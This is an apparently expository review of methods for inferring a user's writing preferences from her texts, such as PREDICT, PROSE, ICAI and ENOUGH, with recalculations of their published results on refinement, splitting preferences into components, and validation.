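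Suppose the model infers that the user likes yellow, blue and green. If no red object was on its route, the program would collect the same three objects as she did, and the loop would stop because the attempt matches her work. But only "likes yellow" is right, and the inferred and true sets together contain six different preferences, so the overlap is 1/6. The mistake would show only in another layout, such as one with a green square, which the program would collect and the user would avoid.

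Over the whole experiment, PREDICT had an average return of 1.40, compared with -0.07 for a system without any preferences and 2.06 for one with the true preferences. PREDICT therefore achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement, even though its preferences matched the true ones only in part, with an average overlap of 0.49.

### Reading the headline figures

PREDICT's best-known result is a 66.2% improvement in the gridworld over behavioural cloning, a standard way of training a program to copy recorded actions. Like the PROSE figures, this is a number of points on the scaled score. The researchers first trained the cloning program on 1,000 trajectories from users with other preferences, then trained it further on the few demonstrations from the target user. It achieved a return of -0.01, hardly better than having no preferences. Beating it shows that a language model can learn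 something from a handful of demonstrations, but it is almost no evidence of the value of refinement.

A fairer baseline is PREDICT's own single-pass version, which uses the same prompts but makes one comparison and one inference, without validation. Its return was 1.22, so the full method is better by (1.40 − 1.22) / (2.06 + 0.07), or about 8.5 points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.15 for both versions, so even this difference is somewhat uncertain.

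The writing results need the same treatment. Over four language models with five seeds each, PROSE had an average PPCM of 1.07 and CIPHER 0.14. With the reference points of -1.00 and 1.83, the improvement is

(1.07 − 0.14) / (1.83 + 1.00) = 0.93 / 2.83 ≈ 33 points

As the previous section explained, about 21 of these points come from better prompts. Calculated from the published scores, the same correction shrinks PREDICT's writing result even more:

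| Experiment | Headline improvement | Improvement over the method's own single-pass version |
|---|---|---|
| PREDICT, gridworld | 66.2 points over behavioural cloning | 8.5 points |
| PREDICT, writing | 41.0 points over CIPHER | 9.7 points |
| PROSE, writing | 33 points over CIPHER | 12 points |

The right-hand column is a much better estimate of what the new procedure contributes, and it is fairly consistent, but it still combines the effect of refinement with the effects of splitting and validation.

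### Which part of the loop matters?

To separate the effects, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues removed parts of PROSE's refinement while keeping the rest. The simplest version inferred preferences from the user's text alone, without an attempt to compare it with. Its PPCM was 0.65. They then added the parts back one at a time:

- One comparison with the assistant's first attempt raised the score to 0.76, a gain of 3.8 points.
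- Several rewrites, all using that same first attempt, raised it to 0.98, a gain of 7.8 points.
- A fresh attempt after every rewrite raised it to 1.07, a gain of 3.2 points.

Refinement as a whole thus added 14.8 points. PROSE beats its single-pass version by less, 12 points, because the single-pass version already includes one comparison.

The scores have standard errors between 0.05 and 0.07, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly three points. The total gain is well above that, and the gain from several rewrites probably is too. Taken alone, the gain from one comparison could be due to chance, as could the gain from fresh attempts.

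The averages also hide large differences between models. The following gains, in points, come from the published scores for each model, and most have a standard error of two to four points:

| Language model | One comparison | Several rewrites | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +5.9 | +13.0 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +3.0 | +9.6 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +8.2 | +3.2 | +0.7 |
| GPT-4o | -1.4 | +4.6 | +8.0 |

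Fresh attempts, the feature that most distinguishes PREDICT and PROSE from earlier methods, made a clear difference only with GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models tested. Weaker models may be unable to use the extra information, because once the obvious differences have gone, the model has to notice subtle ones and express them as an instruction. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o also played the users, so its own attempts may have come unusually close to the demonstrations, making the remaining differences easier to interpret. A test with human users, or with a different model playing them, could distinguish between these explanations, which this experiment can't do.

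PREDICT's earlier results support the same general order. Across the gridworld and the two writing tasks, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report mean gains of 2.3 points for one comparison, 4.3 for more steps, 3.9 for fresh attempts, and 9.0 for refinement as a whole. The parts add up to 10.5 rather than 9.0 because the first figure is the sum of the gains on the three tasks. Their mean is only about 0.8, since one comparison helped with summaries but slightly lowered the scores for emails and the gridworld. In both studies, a single comparison does little, and most of the benefit comes from repeating it.

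It is still unclear how many rewrites are worthwhile. The researchers tried limits of two to five for PROSE and chose five, the highest, for every model. More rewrites might have improved the scores further, or they might have produced more additions like the podcast user's "harmony and enlightenment".

### Better writing or a better description?

Refinement made little difference when the judge rated the similarity of the descriptions themselves to the true preferences on the scale from 0 to 4. Descriptions inferred from the user's text alone averaged 1.32, and those with full refinement averaged 1.49, barely above CIPHER's 1.44. The true preferences scored 3.87 when the judge compared them with themselves.

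Refinement also makes descriptions longer. With GPT-4o, their average length grew from 228 to 447 characters for summaries and from 304 to 532 for emails. None of the ablations held length constant, so some of the improvement in writing may come from giving the assistant more instructions, a few of which happen to be right.

A description doesn't have to resemble the user's true preferences to produce the right text. An assistant told to use hashtags, emojis and attention-grabbing phrases may write something very like a tweet without being told to write one. The loop favours such substitutes because it tests a description only by the attempts it produces. A good substitute may be enough for the researcher's next email. It is less satisfactory if she wants to read and correct the description, or if the assistant has to apply it to an unfamiliar kind of task where the substitute and the real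 preference call for different text.

### What the loop costs

PROSE used 5.87 times as many prompt tokens as its single-pass version and 6.07 times as many output tokens. The earlier PREDICT paper gives the same two figures, although it had a limit of three steps rather than five and used a different set of models, so both figures are best read as "about six times".

For each demonstration, the language model may have to rewrite the description five times and the assistant may have to write five further attempts, in addition to the checks on components. The user doesn't have to wait for this, because her next email needs only the merging of stored preferences and one draft. A provider could run the loop in the background whenever she finishes a text of her own. The loop takes six times as much computation and raises the PPCM score by about 12 points, while better prompts raised it by 21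 points with much less computation. A developer starting from CIPHER would therefore do well to improve the prompts first.

### Newer models and later methods

The language models in these experiments are several generations old, and the published results don't show whether the loop matters more or less with a better model. Refinement as a whole added about 21 points with Qwen2.5-7B and only 11 with GPT-4o, which suggests that a stronger model learns more from the user's text without help. But PROSE's lead over its own single-pass version was about 11 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 15 with GPT-4o, which suggests that the loop helps a stronger model more.

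Work from 2026 bears on this question only indirectly. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, reused PLUME's preferences and the PPCM, but they started from the true preferences and tested a way of adjusting a model's internal activations so that its output follows them. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) includes a method closer to CIPHER. A model sees its own summary and the user's revision and lists the preferences behind the changes, without seeing the preferences that guided the summary.

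SP-REFINE is the method most similar to PROSE. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026) tests it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.4-nano on more than 8,800 cases, using scientific abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts by real people. The model reads four of a user's past texts and fills in a written profile covering 28 aspects of style, with quotations as evidence. It writes a draft based on the past texts, then revises it twice to fit both the profile and the texts. The profile stays the same during these revisions, and the model never sees the user's own version of the new text.

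Repeating the comparison helped little under these conditions. Patel and colleagues scored the first draft and the final text on three measures of overlap with what the user had written. With Grok and GPT, the final text scored higher in 13 of 18 comparisons, but by at most 0.015 on scales from 0 to 1. With DeepSeek, it scored lower in eight of nine. The revisions helped mainly where the first draft had departed from the user's formatting habits.

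The researchers then let the model see the user's actual text while revising. This raised ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, by 0.07 to 0.13 for DeepSeek and Grok, but by no more than 0.016 for GPT. Revising without the user's text changed the score by at most 0.014. Some of the improvement came from copying. After revision, 57% of DeepSeek's abstracts contained an eight-word run from the user's version that appeared in neither the task nor the past texts, compared with 13% of the first drafts.

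These results help explain PROSE's gains. A model learns little from rereading the same examples, however often it revises, but the user's own version of the task gives it information it could not have worked out. PROSE has that version for every task it learns from. Copying can't raise its scores in the same way, because the next task has different content, but a description can still pick up details from a single text that have nothing to do with the user.

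## What is gained by splitting preferences into components?

Repeated rewriting can add stray details to a description, so PREDICT and PROSE split it into preference components before storing it. In an example from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, "write as if the events could happen with emojis interspersed" becomes "write using conditional expressions" and "use emojis". The split can also change the meaning slightly. Here it replaces an effect on the reader with one grammatical way of producing it.

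### Why components are easier to handle

A system can recombine components, so it needs fewer examples to cover many kinds of user. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues write that three components can make nine profiles, but if each is either present or absent, the number is 2³ = 8, including the profile with none. Ten components would give 1,024. PREDICT makes only modest use of recombination because it learns about each user separately, combining preferences it inferred from different demonstrations by the same person.

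One component is also easier to change than a whole description. If the researcher with the blunt emails deletes "end with one emoji", the instruction to number her points stays as it was. A language model revising the description can likewise add or remove a line without rewording the others.

The third reason is that PREDICT later tests its inferences against the user's other texts, and may discard the correct parts of a compound preference if one part fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a description has four parts, each with an independent 80% chance of being right. All four are right only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time, so a system that discards every description containing an error would keep 4 × 0.41 ≈ 1.6 correct parts on average. If it could judge each part separately and without mistakes, it would keep an average of 4 × 0.8 = 3.2.

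### Compound against split preferences

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested this by running PREDICT with and without the split. They could do so only for the writing tasks, because preferences in the PICK UP grid are separate from the start. They expected splitting to improve the scores and to make them vary less between runs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds:

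| Measure | Compound | Split |
|---|---|---|
| PPCM, summaries | 0.81 ± 0.13 | 0.78 ± 0.06 |
| PPCM, emails | 1.09 ± 0.28 | 1.10 ± 0.10 |
| BERTScore, summaries | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.03 |
| BERTScore, emails | 0.13 ± 0.02 | 0.23 ± 0.02 |

Splitting preferences made practically no difference to the quality of the writing, with scaled scores changing by less than one point on both tasks. The PPCM varied less between runs with split preferences, perhaps because when a compound preference contains an error, the system keeps the error in some runs and discards the whole preference in others. However, five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

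The clearest gain is in BERTScore, which measures how similar the inferred description is to the true preferences. A language model called BERT converts each token of both texts into a vector (a list of numbers) that reflects its meaning in context. The calculation then finds, for each token, the most similar token in the other text. Averaging these similarities over the inferred description gives the precision *P*, and averaging them over the true one gives the recall *R*. The usual score combines them:

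*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

"Leave out the greeting" and "no salutation" can therefore score well although they share no words. But so can "begin with a greeting" and "begin without a greeting", which have nearly identical wording but opposite meanings. In the PREDICT experiments, using no preferences scores -0.50 and using the true preferences scores 1.00, so splitting preferences into components closes about 8% of that gap for summaries and 7% for emails.

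Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues chose BERTScore to score descriptions of a user's preferences because it predicted the quality of the assistants' writing better than PRELUDE's measure did. They tested this by giving assistants every possible subset of a user's true preferences. PRELUDE's measure counts a description as correct if it is closer to this user's preferences than to any other user's, so a partly correct description gets the same score as a perfect one.

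Part of the gain may come from the format alone. PLUME's true preferences are a list of short components, and a split description has the same form, which probably raises its BERTScore even if the content is no better. Splitting also doesn't guarantee a high score. A version of PREDICT that inferred preferences from the user's text alone, without comparing it with an attempt, scored only 0.17 for summaries and 0.16 for emails.

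### What splitting can lose

Some preferences are hard to break up. "Write it as a tweet" implies a length, a tone, a way of addressing the reader and other things nobody would think to list. PREDICT often produced instructions to use hashtags and emojis instead, which cover only part of this. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suspect that splitting prevents the model from using richer, many-sided preferences, which might explain why the split version didn't write better. If so, the compound version should have a clear lead on summaries, where every PLUME user has such a format preference, but it led by only 0.03. The model may have trouble naming formats whether or not it has to split them.

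A component can also be broad, such as "write in the style of a tweet", which is a single component in PLUME's list of true preferences. A sensible rule would be to separate two preferences only if a person could plausibly have one without the other. The researcher could number her points without using emojis, so those preferences should be separate. If she uses an emoji only to soften harsh criticism, "use an emoji" and "criticise harshly" should stay together, because "use an emoji" alone would be wrong in a friendly email.

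### Extracting principles from choices

PREDICT splits a description after writing it. A system can also look for separate components from the start, and several methods do this with records of which of two texts people preferred. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse a training technique called constitutional AI, in which a model judges texts by a written list of principles, the "constitution". They start with the judgments and look for the list *c* of at most *n* principles that best allows a language model to reproduce them:

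maximise agreement(original choices, model's choices under *c*), with |*c*| ≤ *n*

Their algorithm, ICAI, has five steps:

1. A language model looks at one pair of texts at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. The language model applies each principle to every pair, and records whether it favours the first text, favours the second or isn't relevant.
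5. The algorithm drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or don't help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and keeps the best.

To see whether ICAI could find unusual preferences, Findeis and colleagues reversed 65 human judgments from the AlpacaEval dataset. Given principles drawn from these reversed judgments, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of 65 new reversed judgments, compared with 27% for a model given no principles. On the original judgments, the principles brought no improvement, because the model's default choices already matched what most people chose. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed judgments, even with the principles GPT-4o had written.

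Explaining one pair at a time has the same weakness as CIPHER's explanations of single edits. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that many ICAI principles were closely tailored to the pair they came from, and that choosing a principle at random from each group can leave one of these representing the whole group. The improved version chooses the principle nearest the centre of the group instead. The 10% rule also removes overly specific principles, but when the subject is one person, it can remove useful ones too. If only one in 20 of the researcher's emails is a review, the rule would discard "open with the most serious fault", which is among the most useful things to know about her.

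*Democratic ICAI*, a variant that Kingslin and colleagues (2026) presented at a workshop, replaces the single explanation of each choice with a debate. Several personas played by a language model offer competing reasons, and the system derives its principles from these. On two creative-writing benchmarks, *Democratic ICAI* reports better predictions than earlier principle-based methods, and language models acting as annotators preferred its lists of principles. A debate can produce explanations that a single pass would miss. But none of the personas made the original choice, so their reasons may be more varied without being the person's own, and approval from other language models can't show whether they are.

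### A list is not a rule for deciding

Suppose the researcher has to choose between two drafts, one with numbered points and a greeting and one with neither. Her list of preferences favours the first draft on one point and the second on the other, but doesn't rank the two points. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how often the lack of a ranking affects the outcome by applying the same ICAI principles in different ways, using three datasets of human choices and six language models.

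In one version, a language model read the whole list of principles and chose between two texts. In another, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two versions agreed on only 73% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The language model matched 64.5% of the human choices, and the majority vote matched 60.7%. Some of the model's accuracy therefore comes from its own judgment in weighing the principles, so the 64.5% overstates how much the list itself explains.

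Clifford and colleagues then filtered out weak principles early and had a model rewrite mediocre ones, using cases where those principles had succeeded and failed. Agreement between the two versions rose to 78%, and the gap between them narrowed to 64.6% for the majority vote against 65.5% for the language model, which suggests that clearer components leave less for the model to fill in.

*Democratic ICAI* offers a decision tree as an alternative judge, which would make the weighing visible. The tree works through a series of questions until it reaches an answer. Trees suit people who rank their preferences, because a tree that checks 29 principles in order of priority needs only 59 endpoints. But trees are bad at adding up many small considerations. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote among *d* principles, where *d* is odd, needs at least 2^((*d*−1)/2)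 endpoints. For 29 principles that is 16,384, too many for anyone to read.

The wording of a single principle can also be ambiguous. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which text it favoured about 72% of the time, compared with 80.5% for repeated runs of the same model. This weakens the case for written descriptions that a user can take from one assistant to another. However, these datasets pool many people's choices, and one person's preferences may be more consistent. An assistant that writes an email also faces fewer conflicts than one that picks between two finished drafts, because it can usually both number the points and leave out the greeting.

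People may also have trouble judging components in isolation. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared ICAI's principles with principles from a method based on people's stated reasons and values. When participants rated 20 principles one by one, they showed no significant preference for either method's principles. Factuality ranked only tenth, although it had been an important factor when people chose between whole constitutions.

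### Shared dimensions with personal weights

Choices between two options have a further problem, which is that the options usually differ in many ways at once. A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably wants small classes and isn't choosing alphabetically, but a statistical model has no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. This example comes from Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*. Their solution is to work out in advance which differences people are likely to care about. For films, the method goes as follows:

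1. An embedding model turns a short text about each film into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The system picks 100 pairs of films, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model gives five reasons to choose each film in a pair.
3. It condenses all these reasons into ten dimensions, each with a name and a description of both ends. "Emotional depth", for example, runs from "emotionally neutral" to "highly emotional".
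4. It compares films in pairs on each dimension, and a statistical model converts the results into a score for every film.
5. A regression finds the direction in the space of vectors that best predicts the scores for each dimension. This ties the name to something the system can calculate.

The dimensions are the same for everyone, and only the weights are personal. If *u*ₖ is the difference between two films on dimension *k* and *θ*ₖ is the user's weight for it, then

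probability of choosing the first film = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ *θ*ₖ*u*ₖ))

A user might have a weight of 1 for humour and -0.5 for action. If the first film is one unit higher than the second on both, the weighted sum is 0.5, and she chooses the first film with a probability of about 62%.

Because the dimensions have names, the system can also show her what it has inferred ("You aren't into action intensity") and let her correct it. It averages her corrections into a second estimate of her weights, *θ̄*. It then fits weights to her choices, adding the penalty (*μ*/2)‖*θ* − *θ̄*‖² to the usual measure of error to keep them close to this estimate. A larger *μ* gives her corrections more influence.

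Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, one with moral dilemmas (450 participants) and one with films (449). Each participant made 20 choices. One group only made choices, a second group could also keep or remove the inferences shown after each choice, and a third group could move each inference along a five-level scale, which ran from "prefer to skip" to "love" for films. The researchers predicted each choice from the other 19. The table shows the gains in accuracy in percentage points. The "tuned" columns use settings chosen afterwards using other participants' data, and the "live" columns use the settings from the experiment itself.

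| Comparison | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, tuned | Films, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions against ten random directions | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Keep or remove, against choices alone | +4.5 | +1.8 | -0.7 | +0.1 |
| Five-level scale, against choices alone | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

With tuned settings, named dimensions gave more than one extra correct prediction in 20 compared with random directions, which is a large gain but over a weak baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues also compared them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the ten unnamed directions along which the options vary most. The named dimensions predicted choices better than PCA for dilemmas and about equally well for films. Their main advantage is therefore that people can read and correct them, without a loss of accuracy.

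Participants' corrections helped less. With tuned settings, the effect sizes (the mean gain divided by its standard deviation across participants) were 0.39 and 0.17 for dilemmas and -0.08 and 0.24 for films, so even the positive effects were small to moderate. With the live settings, only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant. Participants still preferred the summaries that included their corrections in all four cases, including films with the keep-or-remove option, where the corrections had not improved the predictions.

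This approach probably wouldn't work as well for writing. Wojtowicz and colleagues also ran the pipeline on chatbot responses, but didn't test the result on people. The 15 dimensions it found include conciseness, structure and clarity, which are also common terms in generic descriptions. They captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for films, and overlapped far more than the film dimensions did. Fixed dimensions can show that the researcher values directness more than most people do, but no set of weights could express a preference for opening with the most serious fault, because that isn't one of the dimensions.

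### Separating the person from the situation

The researcher may number her points in every email but leave out greetings only in reviews. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to separate stable traits, such as the numbering, from the effects of the situation in *EpiPersona*. A language model turns each of the user's past choices into a vector that represents a possible reason for it. The system then replaces groups of these vectors with the nearest entries in a "codebook", a small set of vectors learned from many users. Because the codebook is small and shared, it has little room for details of one conversation. A trained model then combines the user's entries with the current situation and either describes what she would want there or scores possible responses directly.

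Zhang and colleagues tested the written descriptions on PRISM and Chatbot Arena, two collections of choices between chatbot responses. When GPT-OSS-120B predicted choices from the descriptions, its accuracy on PRISM was 59.4%, compared with 57.5% for the best other method and 56.3% for the same model with no information about the user. On Chatbot Arena the figures were 66.1%, 64.9% and 64.4%. The confidence intervals for the descriptions and the best other method overlap on both datasets, so the advantage is uncertain.

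EpiPersona's accuracy was only 0.043 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) for conversations unlike any in the user's history than for familiar ones, while the accuracy of two methods that summarise the user in words fell by 0.178 and 0.144. We would expect this smaller drop if the codebook had captured something stable about the person.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to split preferences using text alone, by writing a general description of the user and then having a model adapt it to the situation. They report minor improvements from the adaptation, but in their published figures, accuracy fell from 57.5% to about 57% on PRISM and from 64.1% to between 61% and 62.5% on Chatbot Arena. EpiPersona avoids this loss by storing the stable part of the preferences as vectors, but the user cannot read or correct them.

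## How can an inferred preference be checked against the user's other behaviour?

A written description lets the user see what a system has inferred, but it may still contain details that come from only one of her texts. PREDICT and PROSE look for such details by checking the description against her other texts, in a step called validation.

### How validation works

1. The system gathers the components. PREDICT takes them from its final description. PROSE also includes components from earlier rounds of the refinement loop, so a preference that a later rewrite removed gets a second chance.
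2. A language model reads one relevant demonstration at a time and decides whether it confirms or contradicts the component. Its five possible answers run from "strongly contradicts" (-2) through "neutral" (0) to "strongly confirms" (+2).
3. The system averages the scores for each component.
4. It drops every component whose mean is below a threshold.

With scores *v*₁ to *v*ₙ and a threshold *t*, a component therefore stays if

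(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n* ≥ *t*

PREDICT uses a threshold of 0.25 and discards a component only after at least two checks, so that one odd answer from the model can't remove a correct preference. It requires three checks in the PICK UP grid, where the record is more ambiguous. For PROSE, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tried five thresholds between 0 and 1 and chose one for each language model: 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.5 for both GPT-4o models and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-72B. The models probably differ in how readily they answer that a text confirms a preference.

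The same model that inferred the preferences also checks them, using more of the user's work. In the MirageBench self-audits, by contrast, a model only sorted its own claims.

In the following invented example, the system tests three components against four of a user's texts, with a threshold of 0.25:

| Component | Scores | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use emojis | 2, 2, 1, 0 | 1.25 | Stays |
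| Give personal details about characters | 2, -1, -1, 0 | 0 | Dropped |
| Write grammatically | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | Stays |

The inferred preference for emojis passes the check even though one text has none, because the model counted that text as neutral. The inferred preference for personal details fits one text well, but two others are evidence against it.

Whether a chance feature passes the check depends heavily on how the model scores its absence. Suppose a feature appears by chance in one of every five texts, and the system checks three texts for it. If the model gives 2 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, one appearance gives a mean of 0.67, enough to pass a threshold of 0.25 or 0.5. The probability of at least one appearance is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%. If the model gives -1 for absence, the component needs two appearances to pass, and the probability falls to about 10%. The prompts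 for the writing tasks let the model choose how to score absence.

Validation can also remove a preference that is nearly right. In one published example, the model inferred "use rhetorical questions sparingly" for a simulated user who liked rhetorical questions. The user's texts contained more than a few of them, so PROSE dropped the preference, though "use rhetorical questions" would probably have passed.

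### Support without distinctiveness

In the example above, grammatical writing is the least informative component but gets the highest possible score. All four of the user's texts support it, but so would almost anyone else's. Validation measures how consistently the evidence supports a component, but not how well the component distinguishes this user from others, so a generic preference passes easily.

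PROSE discarded "be concise and direct", probably because its simulated users had such unusual tastes. For example, a summary in the form of a screenplay is seldom concise or direct. The researcher with the five blunt emails, however, is both, so the phrase would score 2 every time and stay in her description.

A feature that recurs in a user's writing may also come from the subject matter rather than the user's preferences. For example, PROSE inferred the preference "highlight internal conflict", which Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues mark as incorrect but related to the content of many forum posts. If all of a user's demonstrations summarise posts about personal problems, most will seem to confirm this preference, and more summaries of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. To detect it, the system would need either texts by the same user on other subjects or texts by other users on the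 same subject.

### How much validation improves the writing

To measure the effect of validation, the researchers ran both methods with and without it. The gains below are in points on the scaled score. The PREDICT gains come from the published averages:

| Experiment | Score without validation | Score with validation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREDICT, gridworld (return) | 1.25 | 1.40 | 7.0 |
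| PREDICT, summaries (PPCM) | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| PREDICT, emails (PPCM) | 0.95 | 1.10 | 5.2 |
| PROSE, both writing tasks (PPCM) | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.7 |

The text of the PREDICT paper swaps the gains for summaries and emails, giving 5.2 points for summaries and 1.6 for emails.

All four gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Each PREDICT gain is less than two standard errors, and the PROSE gain is less than one. But a small benefit is more likely than none, because all four differences are positive and, in PROSE, validation raised the PPCM in seven of the eight combinations of language model and task.

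The reported 7-point gain from validation in the gridworld is probably too high. Each user provides only five demonstrations, and PREDICT needs three checks before it can discard a preference component. If it checks components only against earlier demonstrations, as the published algorithm suggests, it can't discard one until after the fourth task, so only the fifth can benefit. Because the reported score is an average over the second to fifth tasks, validation would have to raise the fifth task's score by about 28 points to raise the average by 7. That seems implausible, since validation raised the overlap between inferred and true preferences only from 0.48 to 0.49.

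Even the order of the components seems to matter more than validation. In PROSE, sorting components by length instead of keeping the language model's order reduced performance by an average of 11%.

### Do the discarded components matter?

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues examined PROSE's logs to learn why validation helped so little, and found that the discarded components rarely contradicted the user's true preferences. Some were generic phrases that match the model's default style, and others were details that fitted only one passage. The researchers say the assistant ignores such details when they are irrelevant to the new text.

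The lengths of the descriptions are consistent with this. Averaged over the four language models and two tasks, validation shortened descriptions by about 15%, from 743 to 633 characters, and hardly changed the PPCM. With Qwen2.5-72B, it shortened the average description by a third on the summary task, but the score rose by only 0.02. GPT-4o's descriptions for emails were slightly longer with validation, at 532 characters against 514, yet the PPCM rose by 0.05, the average across all models and tasks. This suggests that some of the measured gain is due to chance.

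But the PPCM can't show that the discarded components had no effect on the writing, because the judge rates it only against the user's true preferences. Suppose an email perfectly follows all four, but a mistaken component led the assistant to add a paragraph of irrelevant personal details. The email still scores 2, although the user would have to delete that paragraph. We would therefore expect a small change in the PPCM whether the assistant ignored the mistaken components or followed them.

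The assistant is less likely to have ignored them all because its instructions tell it to "heavily emphasize the provided preferences", including any that are wrong. A better test would compare texts written with and without the discarded components and measure how much of each the user has to change. Neither paper reports such a test.

For now, the argument for validation rests more on improving the description than on improving the writing. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues defend it by noting that shorter descriptions use fewer tokens. A user who reads her description also benefits if it contains fewer claims based on a single text. However, the judge's ratings of similarity to the true preferences rose only slightly, from 1.43 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 4.

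### Comparison with another user

To tell whether something is distinctive of a user, a system has to compare her with someone else. One common method is to replace her history with another person's and measure how much worse the assistant does. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) points out that another person's history differs in subject matter as well as in preferences. If we replaced the researcher's reviews with a plumber's invoices, the assistant would write worse reviews, but mainly because invoices are poor examples of reviews.

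*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents ENOUGH, a method that reduces this problem by matching. ENOUGH chooses which of a user's past records to put in the prompt, and in what order, and stops when another record isn't worth the extra tokens. A record consists of a context and what the user did in it, such as the abstract of a paper and the title she gave it. For each record, the researchers look for three replacements by other users. These have to come from the same kind of task and be similar in subject, length, date and relevance to the new request. The researchers don't match on what either user did, since that is what the comparison is meant to reveal.

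The comparison uses a task for which the user's true output *y* is known. Let *S* be the set of records in the prompt, and let *L*(*S*) be the average log-probability that the language model assigns to each token of *y* when it has the task and these records. A higher *L* means that the records make the user's actual words more predictable. For one of her records *d* and a matched replacement *m*,

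own gain = *L*(*S*) − *L*(*S* without *d*)

replacement gain = *L*(*S* with *m* in place of *d*) − *L*(*S* without *d*)

specificity of *d* = max(0, own gain) − average of max(0, replacement gain) over the three replacements

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average log-probability of the researcher's sixth email is -2.00 without one of her old reviews and -1.90 with it. Her review's gain is 0.10. Replacing it with each of three reviews by other academics gives -1.94, -1.97 and -2.01. Their gains are 0.06, 0.03 and 0, since negative gains count as zero. The average of these is 0.03, so the specificity of her review is 0.10 - 0.03 = 0.07. The other 0.03 is what the model could have learned from any comparable review.

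ENOUGH averages the specificity over all the records in the prompt. It counts the result only if the records together make *y* more probable than an empty prompt would. Without this condition, records that made *y* less probable could still score well if their replacements lowered its probability even further.

### What happens when the records are swapped

Liu and colleagues tested ENOUGH on six tasks from LaMP, a benchmark built from people's past texts, ratings and other choices. The tasks include predicting product ratings, tagging films and writing headlines. The results below compare several changes to the records in the prompt. The first column of figures is the gain in *L* over a prompt without records, and the second is an index of output quality, set to 100 for the user's own records.

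| Records | Gain in *L* | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 | 100.0 |
| Matched replacement from another user | 0.024 | 99.1 |
| The user's own, with actions attached to the wrong contexts | 0.018 | 98.7 |
| Random replacement from another user | 0.012 | 98.5 |
| Another user's whole set | 0.005 | 98.0 |

A gain of 0.041 means that each token of the user's true output becomes about 4% more probable on average. When matched records from other people replace the user's own, the increase is 2.4%, so the user's records contain something the model can use that comparable records lack. Random replacement reduces the gain by 0.029, compared with 0.017 for matched replacement, so a researcher who relied on random replacement would attribute too much of the benefit to the user's identity.

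Even the 0.024 of the 0.041 probably depends partly on the user, because Liu and colleagues describe replacing *a* record, so the user's other records presumably stayed in the prompt and continued to help. The difference in output quality is also small, less than one point out of 100. An ablation gives clearer evidence that the measure is useful. When ENOUGH chose records without regard to specificity, the quality of its output fell significantly, even though the prompts became only slightly shorter.

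Only 87.5% of the selected records had three acceptable matched replacements, and the analysis leaves out the rest. Someone who writes about a rare subject will be harder to match, so the results may be least informative about the most unusual users. Liu and colleagues stress that they measured an effect on one language model and did not show what causes people to write as they do.

People judged only the finished texts, not the swaps. Three annotators compared ENOUGH with PURPLE, another method for choosing records, on 200 headlines and 200 paraphrased tweets, without knowing which method had produced which text. For consistency with the user's style, they preferred ENOUGH in 61.3% of judgments on headlines and 60.3% on tweets, and PURPLE in 17.7% on both. The rest were ties. ENOUGH also won 58.7% of the overall comparisons. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa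 between 0.41 and 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

These judgments suggest that readers can notice the improvement in style. But ENOUGH differs from PURPLE in several ways, including that it can use fewer records, so the judgments don't show how much the test for specificity contributed. To measure that, annotators would have to compare texts based on the user's own records with texts based on matched replacements.

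ENOUGH selects raw examples rather than writing descriptions, but a similar comparison could work for preference components. A system could measure how much "open with the most serious fault" raises the probability a model assigns to the researcher's next email, then repeat the measurement with a component inferred from another academic's reviews. "Write grammatically" would probably appear in both descriptions and so have a specificity of about zero. Liu and colleagues didn't test this use. It would require access to the model's token probabilities, and the system could make the comparison only after it had the user's own version of the task.

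### When the preference itself changes

All these checks assume that what a user did on one occasion is evidence of what she wants on another. In a footnote to the PREDICT paper, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say they expect preferences to be consistent in similar contexts and within a reasonable span of time. PLUME can't test this assumption, because each of its simulated users has one kind of task and a fixed list of preferences.

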